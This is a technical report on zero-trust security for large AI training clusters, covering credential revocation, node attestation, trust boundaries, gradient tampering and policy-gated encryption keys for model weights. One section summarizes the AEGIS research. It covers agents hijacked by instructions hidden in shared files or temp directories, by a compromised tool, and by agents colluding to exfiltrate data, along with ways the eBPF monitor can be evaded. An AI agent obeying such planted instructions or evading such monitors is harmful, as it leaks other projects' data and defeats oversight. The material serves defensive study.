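Short-lived credentials limit how long a dismissed user or a thief keeps access, but everyone has to renew them more often. Microsoft tried shortening the lifetime of its login tokens and found that this made services less reliable without eliminating the risks. Its alternative, continuous access evaluation, has the identity system notify services as soon as an important event occurs, such as an account being disabled or a password being changed.

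Because Microsoft can revoke access this way, it lets participating programs keep tokens for up to 28 hours instead of the usual one hour. Notifications may take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect, so an administrator who needs to remove someone immediately should revoke their sessions instead of only removing them from a project group. Microsoft maintains that the longer tokens don't weaken security, but this depends on the notifications arriving. A training cluster could combine both methods, using notifications to end access within minutes and one-hour certificates to limit the damage if a notification is lost.

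The same approach is less developed for programs than for people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can revoke a program's access by marking its identity as compromised. But Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says this protection applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its cloud data. The protection also excludes managed identities, which Azure creates for programs so that developers don't have to handle passwords. A training job that reads from ordinary cloud storage is therefore not covered.

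An open standard for these notifications exists. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define messages that correspond closely to the four checks:

- "Session revoked" ends a user's session, and "token claims change" reports a new role.
- "Credential change" reports that someone has replaced or revoked a password or certificate.
- "Device compliance change" reports that a machine no longer meets policy, or meets it again.
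- "Risk level change" reports a new estimate of the danger from a user, device or session, rated low, medium or high.

These messages report what has changed and leave the response to the receiver. This suits training clusters, where the same change might justify ending a login session immediately but draining a job. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has since published common requirements so that products from different companies can exchange these messages. A cluster operator would still have to connect the messages to the scheduler, for example with a small service that receives "session revoked", finds the user's jobs and holds, signals or cancels each one.

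In SPIRE, an operator can start revoking a job's access by deleting its registration. By default, the server and its agents each check for changes about every five seconds. The agents then stop renewing the job's certificate, but the current one remains valid for up to an hour. To end access sooner, the operator has to block the job at the storage servers or network cards, or withdraw the decryption keys it needs.

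### Checking machines at checkpoints and restarts

Attestation can run without interrupting training because it doesn't involve the GPUs: a security chip on the node signs the measurements, and a separate server checks them. Measurements taken at start-up don't reveal later changes in memory, so repeating the same report every hour adds little unless the node also measures software that loads later.

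Restarts allow a more thorough check. A job as large as the Llama 3 run restarts several times a day, and while it is down, the scheduler can replace any node that fails attestation with a spare. According to SPIFFE, a SPIRE agent that keeps its private key only in memory has to prove its node's identity again whenever the agent restarts, so an operator can trigger this check by restarting the agent along with the job. New start-up measurements require rebooting the node itself. Operators can reboot a few spare nodes at a time and swap them in, so that the whole job doesn't have to wait.

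Smaller clusters restart too rarely for operators to rely on failures as occasions to verify nodes. Lablup's cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, and at that rate there is about an 11% chance that a given week has none. Checkpoints are more regular, so the operator can collect measurements from every node around the time of each save and record with the checkpoint whether all of them passed. If a node later fails a check, the team can return to the last checkpoint made before the problem appeared, although an attacker who can falsify the measurements could evade detection.

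A failed measurement may also mean that somebody updated the firmware and forgot to update the approved list. If several nodes fail measurement right after scheduled maintenance, draining them makes more sense than immediate termination. An unexplained change on one node is more worrying, and the operator should isolate that node.

Newer training software makes isolating a node less disruptive. *PHOENIX* replaces a failed machine while the others keep their progress, so the job repeats at most the interrupted step instead of returning to a checkpoint. *TrainMover* also aims to avoid the long downtime of a full restart, and it covers planned maintenance as well as failures. Security teams could use such tools to replace a suspect node. The new node should copy the model from a healthy peer, since the suspect node's copy could carry over any tampering.

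### An employee dismissed on day ten

Suppose an engineer starts the 30-day job and the company dismisses them on day ten. The job has already used 3.9 million GPU-hours, the rest of the team still needs the model, and there is no evidence of wrongdoing. Disabling the engineer's account prevents new logins, but the job continues because Slurm doesn't check the login system again.

How long a job keeps running after its owner is dismissed may depend on settings that nobody chose with a dismissal in mind. If the job uses the engineer's Kerberos ticket, it loses access to its files when that ticket expires, up to 10 hours later. If the scheduler checks the owner's account at every launch, the job can't restart after its next hardware failure. With a failure every 3.1 hours on average, the chance of one within 10 hours is 96%. The account check is meant to keep out former employees, but here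 it would also stop a run that the company wants to finish.

Letting the job run unchanged is also risky. The engineer may have added code that sends data out or accepts outside commands, left other jobs in the queue, or kept a copy of a shared password. If the job has its own identity, the company can deal with these risks separately:

1. The user directory disables the engineer's account and sends a "session revoked" message.
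2. The login gateway and API close the engineer's sessions and reject their tokens. The scheduler holds their queued jobs.
3. The training job keeps renewing its own credentials, and another authorized engineer takes responsibility for it.
4. That engineer compares the running code with the last reviewed version, looks for unexpected outgoing connections, and replaces any secrets that the dismissed employee could read.
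5. If nobody takes over within a set time, such as 24 hours, the scheduler drains the job. The team can resume it from the checkpoint later.

Oak Ridge's S3M comes close to this arrangement. It runs jobs under a project account, which would remain active if this engineer were dismissed, but sharing the account makes it harder to find the jobs the engineer submitted.

If there is evidence of sabotage, the company should instead terminate the job immediately and work out which checkpoints it can still trust. Returning to day eight would discard two days of training, or about 790,000 GPU-hours, more than 100 times the GPU-hours lost to the stop itself. Keeping older checkpoints and a record of every code change can reduce this loss by letting investigators find the last point before the sabotage.

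Revoking a dismissed administrator's access takes more work. SchedMD equates the power to create Slurm login tokens with root access to the whole cluster, because whoever holds the signing key can create a token for any user. An administrator who copied that key can still use it after their account is disabled, so the company has to replace the key, along with any shared scheduler key, and may have to drain the job first.

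### When an authenticated agent leaves its task

The remaining check, whether a program is behaving as authorized, matters most for AI agents, because their actions depend partly on what they read. *Attestation is All You Need*, by researchers at Texas Tech University and NVIDIA, addresses hijacked agents that still have valid credentials. An agent analyzing genetic data for one project might follow an attacker's instructions hidden in a file and send another project's data to the outside language model it uses. Network monitoring would probably not detect this, because the agent's traffic to the language model is encrypted and allowed.

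The paper's system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile of permitted actions. The profile lists the files the agent may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run, its limits on time, memory and data, and the projects it may move information between. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

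A monitor on the node then uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to record when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to other machines or starts programs. Every second, the monitor sends a signed report to a central verifier, which compares the agent's actions with its profile. The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one writes a file and another soon reads it, they may be working together to get data out, even if each looks harmless alone.

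AEGIS uses Slurm to respond to violations according to their severity. For a minor violation, it limits the agent's processor time and memory. For a moderate one, it removes access to shared files. For a severe one, it suspends the job, and for a critical one, it ends the job and revokes its credentials.

The researchers tested four attacks: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions left in a temporary directory by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents that cooperated to remove data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. That delay mostly reflects the test design, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. With 10-second intervals, detection took five seconds.

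In a separate simulation, three simpler defenses each caught two of the four attacks, and a system that studied each agent's behavior in isolation caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but only with an optional layer that searches for known attack phrases. With that layer off, as it is by default, AEGIS missed the compromised tool. An attacker could disguise the phrases, a weakness the researchers point out in other systems that rely on known patterns.

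The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time at the one-second setting. In stress tests that did nothing but open or read files, the monitor made those operations 24% to 28% slower, though few real programs spend all their time this way. In simulations of larger systems, the total overhead was 1.1% for 10 agents and 4% for 500. The researchers ran the real monitor on only one node, and they say the central verifier isn't yet suitable for systems with thousands of nodes.

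AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 legitimate actions across six workflows, which is encouraging, but 42 actions are too few to establish a low error rate. If they were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 7% per action at the usual 95% confidence level. Small error rates also matter more when checks are frequent. If AEGIS sent one report per second from each of the 2,048 nodes in the 30-day job, it would send 5.3 billion reports. One false alarm per million reports would then mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, so an operator could not let every alarm stop the job.

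The design trusts the node's kernel, so an attacker with root could falsify the evidence. Even when the evidence is accurate, a hijacked agent that stays within its profile commits no violation. This makes a loose profile dangerous, so the researchers recommend that a person review profiles where security matters most.

A training program's normal behavior should be easier to describe than an agent's, because for weeks it only reads one data set, exchanges data with known nodes and writes checkpoints. Any attempt to open another project's files or contact an outside address would stand out. But AEGIS observes a program through its requests to the kernel, and RDMA transfers bypass the kernel once the connection is set up. AEGIS could therefore detect a training program opening the wrong file, but not sending a false gradient to other nodes over RDMA.

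## One trusted enclave or checks at every node

Neither AEGIS nor network access controls can detect a false gradient, so the nodes of a training job have to trust one another to some degree. An operator can still choose how many machines share that trust. They can guard the cluster's entrances closely and let everything inside communicate freely, or they can have every node verify its neighbors. NIST's draft overlay is closer to the single enclave because it counts a supercomputer's zones as one component, while the tenets of SP 800-207 are closer to checks at every node.

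### Six units of trust

A unit of trust is a group of machines or programs that accept one another's requests without further proof. NIST calls this an implicit trust zone. The table lists the main candidates from largest to smallest. The last column assumes that an attacker has gained root on one node of a 2,048-node cluster.

| Unit | What it contains | What enforces its boundary | Other nodes the attacker can reach |
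|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | Every node, often with storage and management systems | Login gateway and firewall | 2,047 |
| Tenant | All the nodes that one customer or institution uses | The provider's network controller | 1,023, with two equal tenants |
| Job | The nodes that the scheduler assigned to one job | Network cards, switches and storage servers | 255, with eight equal jobs |
| Rack | The nodes in one cabinet | The rack's own hardware | 17, with 18 nodes in a rack |
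| Node | One server and its programs | The other nodes, or a DPU | Only those that its work requires |
| Process | One running program | The node's operating system | Same as for a node, since root overrides the boundary |

These units don't always fit inside one another. A 256-node job fills 14 racks of 18 nodes and takes four nodes in a fifteenth. If the operator doesn't let jobs share a rack, eight such jobs need 120 racks instead of 114, and 112 nodes sit idle.

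### How far one compromised node reaches

In a single enclave, an attacker on one node can open connections to all 2,047 others. If the cluster runs eight jobs of 256 nodes each and its switches block traffic between jobs, the attacker can reach only the 255 other nodes in the same job. If one job fills the cluster, separating jobs doesn't reduce the number of nodes the attacker can reach.

Real jobs differ in size. If separated jobs of *n*₁, *n*₂, … nodes fill a cluster of *N* nodes, a randomly chosen node can reach (*n*₁² + *n*₂² + …) / *N* − 1 others on average. In a 2,048-node cluster, eight equal jobs give 255, the minimum for eight jobs, while one job of 1,600 nodes and seven of 64 give 1,263. A company that devotes most of its cluster to one model therefore gains much less from job separation than a university with hundreds of users.

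Finer rules help somewhat when one job fills the cluster. In Meta's configuration for Llama 3, which also used 2,048 servers, each server has at most 142 partners over the fabric. If servers accept connections only from these partners, a compromised one can directly reach 7% of the cluster. But the servers form a 16 by 128 grid, and each server's partners are in its row or column, so the attacker can reach any one of the remaining 1,905 servers by breaking into one partner first.

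An attacker who can contact a node still needs a flaw or a credential to take it over. In a cluster of identical nodes, a flaw that compromises one will often compromise the rest. Shared services can also undo the separation. If every node holds the same scheduler key, an attacker whose network access is limited to 255 other nodes can in practice reach 2,047.

Separation also leaves the chance of a break-in somewhere on the cluster unchanged. If each node independently has a 1-in-10,000 chance of compromise in a given month, the chance that at least one of the 2,048 nodes is compromised that month is about 19%. In an enclave, every project is exposed to that 19% risk. With eight separate jobs, each job has only a 2.5% chance of having an intruder among its own nodes.

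### The case for a single enclave

Supporters of a single enclave can argue that checks at every node slow training and that one boundary is easier to run than thousands. They can also argue that a cluster has few entry points and that a small team can audit it.

The need for speed justifies leaving gradient traffic uninspected, but not omitting boundaries that hardware can enforce. Friese and colleagues isolated jobs from each other on Slingshot network cards with almost no slowdown, and a check on the scheduler's or storage server's management interface doesn't involve gradient traffic.

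Simplicity is a stronger argument for the enclave. An enclave needs one set of firewall rules, whereas checks at 2,048 nodes need certificates, renewals, synchronized clocks and a policy for each connection. An operator can generate most of the rules from the scheduler's allocation instead of writing them by hand, but the software that generates them then becomes another critical system. A company with one large job and a few engineers could lose more training time to faults in these systems than to intruders.

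The claim that a cluster has few ways in is true of its network connections. A well-guarded cluster may have only a login gateway, some data transfer nodes and a separate gateway for administrators. But users are allowed to bring outside code in through those entrances and run it, including every job script, container image and software library. The argument is therefore strongest for a company cluster that runs one reviewed program for months, and weak for a shared supercomputer where thousands of researchers may install their own software.

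Sampling makes large clusters easier to audit. Walker and colleagues scan one node of each type, because nodes of the same type generally have the same configuration. In their example, 12 types of node, three kinds of scan and three separate systems come to 108 scans, and the total would be the same with 200 compute nodes or 2,048. Scanning a node takes about 15 minutes, and the scans can run in parallel.

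However, a sample tests the configuration the operator intended. If an attacker has altered one compute node in 2,048, a scan of one randomly chosen node has a 0.05% chance of finding it. Checks at every node are also easier to audit when the nodes are identical, because they can all follow the same policy. Walker and colleagues don't themselves recommend a single enclave. They advise operators to divide a system into trust zones, since an attacker who has compromised nodes in one zone will generally try to enter the next.

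### The case for checks at every node

The argument for checks at every node is that some node will eventually be compromised, and that one compromised machine should not give an attacker access to the others. Operators publish little about intrusions, so it is uncertain how soon this will happen. If each node's monthly chance of compromise is one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one node in the cluster is compromised drops from 19% to 0.2% a month. Over three years that still comes to about 7%, a large risk for a company whose cluster holds its most valuable model.

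Whether checks at the nodes would contain an intruder depends on where each check runs. An attacker with root on a compromised node can turn off that node's firewall, but not one on a healthy neighbor or on a DPU. The neighbor also needs to tell nodes apart, so each node must have its own credential instead of a shared key.

The remaining objection to checks at every node is that they could slow training. Checking connections only when they open avoids most of the slowdown that security agents can cause, because a training job opens nearly all its connections at the start. An operator can therefore have every node check its neighbors without running a heavy security agent on any of them.

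### What a node has to accept from its partners

In a synchronous job, a node that rejects a partner's gradient can't finish the training step, but it can at least verify where the gradient came from. An authentication code can show that a set of numbers came from a particular node and that nobody altered them on the way. However, an attacker who controls that node can send false numbers with a valid code.

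Averaging doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each of the 2,048 nodes contributes one gradient, and the honest average is *g*. An attacker who wants to shift the average by *d* can add 2,048*d* to the gradient from node 731:

(*g*₁ + … + (*g*₇₃₁ + 2,048*d*) + … + *g*₂₀₄₈) / 2,048 = *g* + *d*

Many training programs limit the size of the combined gradient. That restricts how far one step can move the model, but the step may still go in the attacker's direction.

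A very large contribution might set off an alarm, so a careful attacker would make the addition no larger than an ordinary node's gradient. Each step would shift the average by only 1/2,048 of that size. But if the attacker always pushes in the same direction, the shifts add up to one full gradient after 2,048 steps, or about 11 hours at 20 seconds a step, and to about 63 full gradients over a 30-day job. Whether that is enough to change a model's behavior depends on the model and on how strongly the honest nodes' gradients counteract the shift.

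Hardware attestation can confirm that a node runs the approved training program. If a trusted execution environment also prevents root from altering that program, the gradients come from the approved code. They can still be wrong if the attacker has changed the training data or found a flaw in the code, or if the hardware is faulty.

An operator could also have spare nodes recompute a random 1% of all gradients and compare the results. A node that falsifies every step then has a 63% chance of being caught within 100 steps, about 33 minutes, and is almost certain to be caught within 1,000. A node that falsifies only one step has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The comparison must also allow for small rounding differences between GPUs, and an attacker could avoid detection by keeping its changes within that allowance. If one copy of the model is split across several nodes, the spares have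 to repeat the whole group's work.

Checks at every node are much more useful for resources that a training job doesn't need. A training node writes new checkpoints and, after a failure, reads the latest one, so the storage server can refuse all other reads of checkpoints and any attempt to change an old one. An attacker on the node could still collect the current weights as they pass through its memory, but could not steal the hundreds of earlier versions that a cluster like Lablup's accumulates. The attacker also could not destroy the copies the team would need to recover from sabotage.

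A training node also doesn't need to contact a neighbor's management controller, change the fabric's settings or submit jobs under another user's name. Other systems can refuse all these requests without delaying gradient exchange. In the eight-job example, refusing connections from outside the job also protects the 1,792 nodes in the other seven jobs.

The answer therefore depends on the type of traffic. For gradients, the smallest practical unit of trust is the job, or the groups within it that exchange data. For traffic to storage, management systems and other jobs, checking each node's requests adds little overhead and contains most of the damage. Even a company with one job that fills its cluster benefits from the storage and management checks.

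### The Texas A&M rule

Texas A&M University comes close to the enclave position in one respect, because its rule waives security agents on compute nodes behind guarded access nodes. One agent used on campus, Nessus Agent, collects data on a machine's configuration and software. The university's *Vulnerability Assessment* recommends it for servers in general, so without a waiver, compute nodes would probably have such agents too.

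The waiver has a practical argument in its favor besides speed. Under the university's instructions, Nessus Agent must be on a network with internet access so it can reach a central server. To install this security tool on a closed cluster of 2,048 nodes, the operator would have to open a route out of the enclave for every node or build a relay. Since the nodes are largely identical, most of the agents would report the same thing.

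But the rule reduces scrutiny of a node because of its location on the network, and zero trust rejects that reasoning. The rule is reasonable if something else checks the nodes, such as DPUs, storage servers that restrict each job, or attestation at every restart. If the guarded access node is the only control, an intruder who gets past it reaches nodes that are monitored less than an ordinary office server.

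Other universities also focus on entry points. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* requires separate networks for management, computing and storage, and a review of logs from login nodes, schedulers and management interfaces, but not from compute nodes. The three networks still contain an attack better than a single enclave would, because a compromised compute node can't automatically contact the management systems.

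### FRIDGE's tenancy inside a shared supercomputer

FRIDGE, a British project led by the Alan Turing Institute, uses the tenant as its unit of trust. Researchers who study sensitive data, such as health records, usually work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system with strict rules about who may enter and what may leave. These environments generally aren't supercomputers, and supercomputers generally don't meet their rules. O’Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, explains how the project extends an existing environment into a shared machine:

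1. The supercomputer's host, in Cambridge or Bristol, isolates a group of nodes from the internet and from the rest of the machine.
2. The host hands control of those nodes to an outside institution, such as the Turing Institute or King's College London, which sets them up as part of its own research environment.
3. The institution connects the two parts through a secure tunnel. They can then communicate with each other and with nothing else.

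Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the host is responsible for isolating the area, called a tenancy, and for the hardware, the network and the Kubernetes clusters. The outside institution approves researchers, manages their logins, encrypts the data and decides which results may leave. This lets the institution keep its existing rules for the data, so the owner of a health dataset doesn't have to negotiate a complex new agreement with every supercomputing center.

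The Alan Turing Institute's *Architecture and Governance* requires data, programs and network traffic inside a tenancy to be opaque to other tenancies and to the host system, and no single failure should be enough to let data out. O'Reilly acknowledges that the host's staff can't legally look inside a tenancy but would still be technically able to if they broke the hosting agreement. FRIDGE therefore uses technology to protect tenants from each other, but relies partly on a contract to protect them from the host. O'Reilly accepts that this may not be enough for highly sensitive data.

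Harding, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *K8TRE and FRIDGE* that FRIDGE defines the secure tenancy without prescribing what runs within it. This leaves open how much the nodes inside a tenancy should trust one another. An institution could treat its nodes as a single enclave or separate every project.

Shared data makes it harder to isolate tenancies from one another. The project's datasets include UK Biobank, which follows 500,000 people, and a collection of 170,000 brain images from 40,000 patients. One of the main challenges O'Reilly lists is hosting a single copy of each dataset while enforcing its provider's access rules. A shared copy is easier to update, but every tenancy that uses it depends on the same storage controls.

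By early 2026, FRIDGE was not yet a routine service, but DARE UK, the research program behind the original project, had reported a working prototype and tests on Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. A follow-on project described in DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* will connect research environments at the Turing Institute and King's College London to Dawn and Isambard-AI, for studies of heart images, breast cancer and brain scans. In February, O'Reilly invited other centers to try FRIDGE starting in the summer. The team was still working out how to serve hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers.

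Another project, TRUSTEE, is meant to remove the need to trust the host by running the tenancy's work in trusted execution environments, so that the host could not read the data even if it broke the agreement. O'Reilly says the work involves evaluating what current processors and GPUs can do, then testing on supercomputers.

### Vera Rubin and the rack as a unit

Until recently, this kind of hardware protection covered at most one GPU server. On servers with NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, a mode called Protected PCIe covers eight GPUs and four switches, but NVIDIA left the NVLink connections between them unencrypted to improve performance. On its later Blackwell servers, NVIDIA protects up to eight GPUs and also encrypts NVLink.

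Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 18 nodes, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every connection among the rack's GPUs, CPUs and NVLink network. In a briefing covered by CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA representative called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" and said its protection covers training data.

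A rack is a natural unit to attest because its GPUs already share one fast network. If an operator could attest each rack as a whole, a 2,048-node cluster would need 114 trust decisions instead of 2,048. The enclave's encryption would also hide the model from the cloud provider's administrators, whom a firewall between jobs doesn't keep out.

Attesting a rack is harder than attesting a server because the evidence has to cover dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system, a challenge that two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described in the abstract of a June conference talk. The evidence must also show that these parts belong together. Otherwise an attacker could relay genuine evidence from a GPU elsewhere or substitute another component. Nertney and Gilson also mention gaps in the standards for attestation policies and inconsistent implementations across the industry.

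A larger unit also means that each false alarm idles more hardware. Suppose a check wrongly rejects one processor in 10,000. A rack with 108 GPUs and CPUs would then fail about 1% of the time, and at least one of the 114 racks would fail at 71% of job launches. Each wrongly rejected processor would idle all 72 GPUs in its rack. The operator would need spare racks or a policy that allows a quick second check.

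Most large jobs also extend beyond one rack. NVIDIA describes the protected domain as 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects, so gradients sent to another rack over the fabric need separate protection. The receiving rack has to accept them, just as a node accepts its partners' gradients. Within the rack, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the approved training program would still have access to whatever that program can read.

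By late 2026, customers could buy or rent the hardware. Supermicro had begun shipping the racks by September 29, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, reported on October 1 that CoreWeave offered them in its cloud. Oracle made them generally available on October 27, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). These launches don't establish that customers can rent a rack with rack-wide protection turned on.

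NVIDIA has made the protection easier to use on dedicated machines. On October 21, it launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets an AI company run its own software on a provider's servers without giving the provider access. Jiemian News, a Chinese business outlet, reported that NVIDIA also extended its protection to the older Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems. The report doesn't list Vera Rubin NVL72 as an addition. It names CoreWeave among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing in some form.

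Evidence from training is still missing. The customers that NVIDIA features, including Apple and the speech company Deepgram, use the protection to run finished models. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of normal performance also comes from tests of finished models, on Blackwell GPUs. Even if training did as well, a 2% loss over a 30-day job on 16,384 GPUs would be about 236,000 GPU-hours, as much as 35 immediate terminations would lose. An operator would need to measure that loss on a job that spans many racks before making the rack its unit of trust.

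## Encryption keys for model weights that are released only under policy

An operator can control who reads a model, even if every node in the cluster trusts every other node, by encrypting the model's files and using a separate service, the key broker, to restrict which machines get the keys. An intruder who mounts the file system under a false user ID can copy every checkpoint but can't read them. The files also stay encrypted if someone steals a disk or a backup.

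### Envelope encryption

If the broker encrypted the files itself, terabytes would have to pass through it at every checkpoint. Envelope encryption avoids this with two layers of keys. The program that writes a file picks a random data key *D* and encrypts the file *F* with it. The broker encrypts *D* with a second key *K*, called the key-encryption key, which never leaves the broker. The storage system then holds two items:

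- the encrypted file, E(*D*, *F*)
- the wrapped key, E(*K*, *D*)

The program erases its copy of *D* when it no longer needs the key. To read the file later, a program sends the wrapped key to the broker. If the policy allows the request, the broker recovers *D* and returns it. The program then decrypts the file. The broker handles only a 32-byte key, however large the file is.

The operator can keep *K* in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends an HSM for the keys that protect stored weights. But an HSM alone doesn't establish who should get a key. If the broker checks only a password or certificate, an attacker with root on a node can use that node's valid credentials to get the key.

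### How a node obtains a key

Attestation lets the broker base its decision on what the node is running. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, a reference architecture from March 2026, describes a release process of this kind. With some details filled in, it works as follows:

1. The node starts a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware measures the firmware and software as they load, by computing a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte.
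2. A small program in the virtual machine, the attestation agent, contacts the broker and receives a random number.
3. The CPU and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements. The evidence includes the random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, and a public key that belongs to this virtual machine.
4. The broker forwards the evidence to a verifier, which compares it with a list of known-good measurements. The verifier can pass specialized evidence on to services run by NVIDIA or Intel.
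5. If the evidence is sound, the agent receives a token and uses it to request a particular key.
6. The broker checks the request against its policy.
7. The broker encrypts the data key so that only this virtual machine can read it. The key enters protected memory, where the program uses it to decrypt the model.

The GPU signs its report with a private key that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, neither software nor firmware ever has access to that key. An attacker with root on the node therefore can't forge the report.

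The attacker could instead target the list of known-good measurements, because anyone who can add an entry can get malicious software approved. People who don't administer the cluster should therefore control the list. The attestation evidence also has gaps, and Superuser reports that NVIDIA is working with open-source developers to extend it from CPUs and GPUs to network cards, DPUs and storage.

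### A sample policy

Sound evidence establishes what a machine is running, but not whether that machine should have a particular model. The policy supplies the missing conditions. For a 30-day training job, it might require all of the following:

| Condition | Required value | What the broker checks |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Number 48213, on a node currently assigned to it | A statement signed by the scheduler's policy service |
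| Software | Training image 7.2, its approved settings and listed firmware versions | The verifier's result |
| Time | March 1 to April 4, 2027 | The broker's own clock |
| Human approval | One named researcher and one named security engineer, neither of them the job's owner | Signatures made with hardware keys |
| Operation | Write new checkpoints; read the latest one | The label on the wrapped key |

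The two people approve the job only once, since it may restart several times a day and nobody could approve every restart at night. Any change to the training image alters its measurement, so both people must approve the new version before it can get a key. Reading an older checkpoint also requires a new approval, so a hijacked node can't collect earlier versions of the model.

The software condition includes settings because an approved program can do harm with the wrong ones. An attacker might leave the training code untouched but send its output elsewhere. NVIDIA warns in its documentation that settings supplied by Kubernetes can be manipulated unless the operator delivers them as protected secrets.

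### One checkpoint from writing to deletion

Suppose the job trains a model with a trillion parameters on 2,048 nodes. Training commonly uses 16 bytes per parameter: two for the working weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the optimizer keeps. That makes 16 terabytes, or about 8 gigabytes per node. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, so the estimate is slightly high. Solar Open's checkpoints were 1.2 terabytes for 102 billion parameters, or about 12 bytes per parameter.

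Every 30 minutes, each node creates a new data key in protected memory and encrypts its 8 gigabytes of the checkpoint with AES-256-GCM, a standard method that also produces a tag for detecting later changes. The tag covers the job number and training step, so an attacker can't relabel an old checkpoint as a new one. The broker creates one key-encryption key for the whole checkpoint. If this is a key pair and the broker distributes the public halves in advance, nodes can wrap their data keys without contacting the broker, so the job can keep saving checkpoints during a broker outage.

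The storage servers, the backup system and their administrators handle only encrypted data. They can still delete it or make it unavailable, so the operator needs separate backups and rules against deletion.

**Restart.** When a node fails, the scheduler assigns a spare and its policy service signs the new allocation. The spare goes through attestation and requests the data key for the failed node's part of the checkpoint. The other nodes can reuse the keys they already have if their virtual machines are still running. Otherwise, all 2,048 nodes must request keys again. At the Llama 3 failure rate, this would require about 475,000 key releases in 30 days.

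**Key rotation.** By the end of the job, the cluster has written 1,440 checkpoints, encrypted with 2.9 million data keys. To replace the key-encryption keys, the broker rewraps only the data keys, about 94 megabytes in all, and leaves the 23 petabytes of checkpoints unchanged. Replacing the key-encryption keys doesn't help if a thief already has a data key, because that key still opens the old file. The operator must re-encrypt the file under a new data key, and any copy the thief has already made remains readable.

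To delete a checkpoint, the broker destroys the checkpoint's key-encryption key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backup tapes and stolen disks. This works only if the broker's own backups no longer contain the key and nobody has kept a data key or an unencrypted copy.

### How long the encryption takes

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best available speeds. On a server with eight B200 GPUs, one processor core could encrypt about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-256-GCM. At that speed, a core would need 7.8 / 13.9 ≈ 0.56 seconds to encrypt one node's 7.8-gigabyte part of the checkpoint.

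The data also has to leave the protected GPUs over an encrypted link, which carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. Each of the eight GPUs holds roughly one gigabyte, so this adds a tenth of a second if all eight transfer at once. Even if training stopped for the full 0.66 seconds at every checkpoint, the job would lose only 0.04% of its time. Over 30 days on 16,384 GPUs, it would lose about 4,300 GPU-hours, less than it would lose from one immediate termination.

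Decryption adds little time to a restart that takes ten minutes. In one test, data moved from CPU to GPU at only 3.5 gigabytes per second, but even at that rate, one gigabyte per GPU would load in about 0.3 seconds.

Attestation may take longer. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes or how long a protected virtual machine takes to start. If the verifier uses a tenth of a second of processor time per node, checking all 2,048 nodes takes about 205 seconds on one core or six seconds on 32. An operator should test this at full scale.

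### NVIDIA's reference architecture

NVIDIA's March 2026 design applies key release to Kubernetes. Each pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, gets its own lightweight virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. The design treats the host's operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the cloud provider as untrusted. The virtual machine downloads and unpacks its software inside protected memory, so the host never handles an unencrypted copy. It also enforces a fixed list of permitted commands, which stops a Kubernetes administrator from opening a command line inside the container and reading the weights.

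According to NVIDIA, the design protects data, weights and running programs from inspection by the host, and verifies the software before it releases any secrets. The exclusions are important for training:

- Flaws in the approved application remain exploitable.
- The infrastructure operator can still refuse to run a job or stop it.
- Applications have to secure their own network connections and storage.
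- Most physical attacks are out of scope, so the hardware has to be in a secure building.

The third exclusion covers much of what a training job does, since its nodes continuously exchange gradients and write checkpoints. The design also works one server at a time. NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a server to use confidential mode and, if a job needs several of them, to belong to one virtual machine. This suits large training jobs, which usually take whole servers, but the job's own software has to protect traffic between servers.

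NVIDIA intends the architecture mainly for companies that want to run someone else's finished model on their own machines. *Confidential Computing for AI* refers to inference, meaning the use of a trained model, and a more detailed design, last updated in June (NVIDIA, 2026), has the same focus. In that design, the model's provider controls both the encrypted model and its keys. A company that trains its own model on rented servers could use the same arrangement and not let the cloud provider control the broker.

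### Evidence from training

NVIDIA's published performance results, including its figure of up to 98% of normal performance, are also for inference. Its tests used one model on one type of eight-GPU server, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the text.

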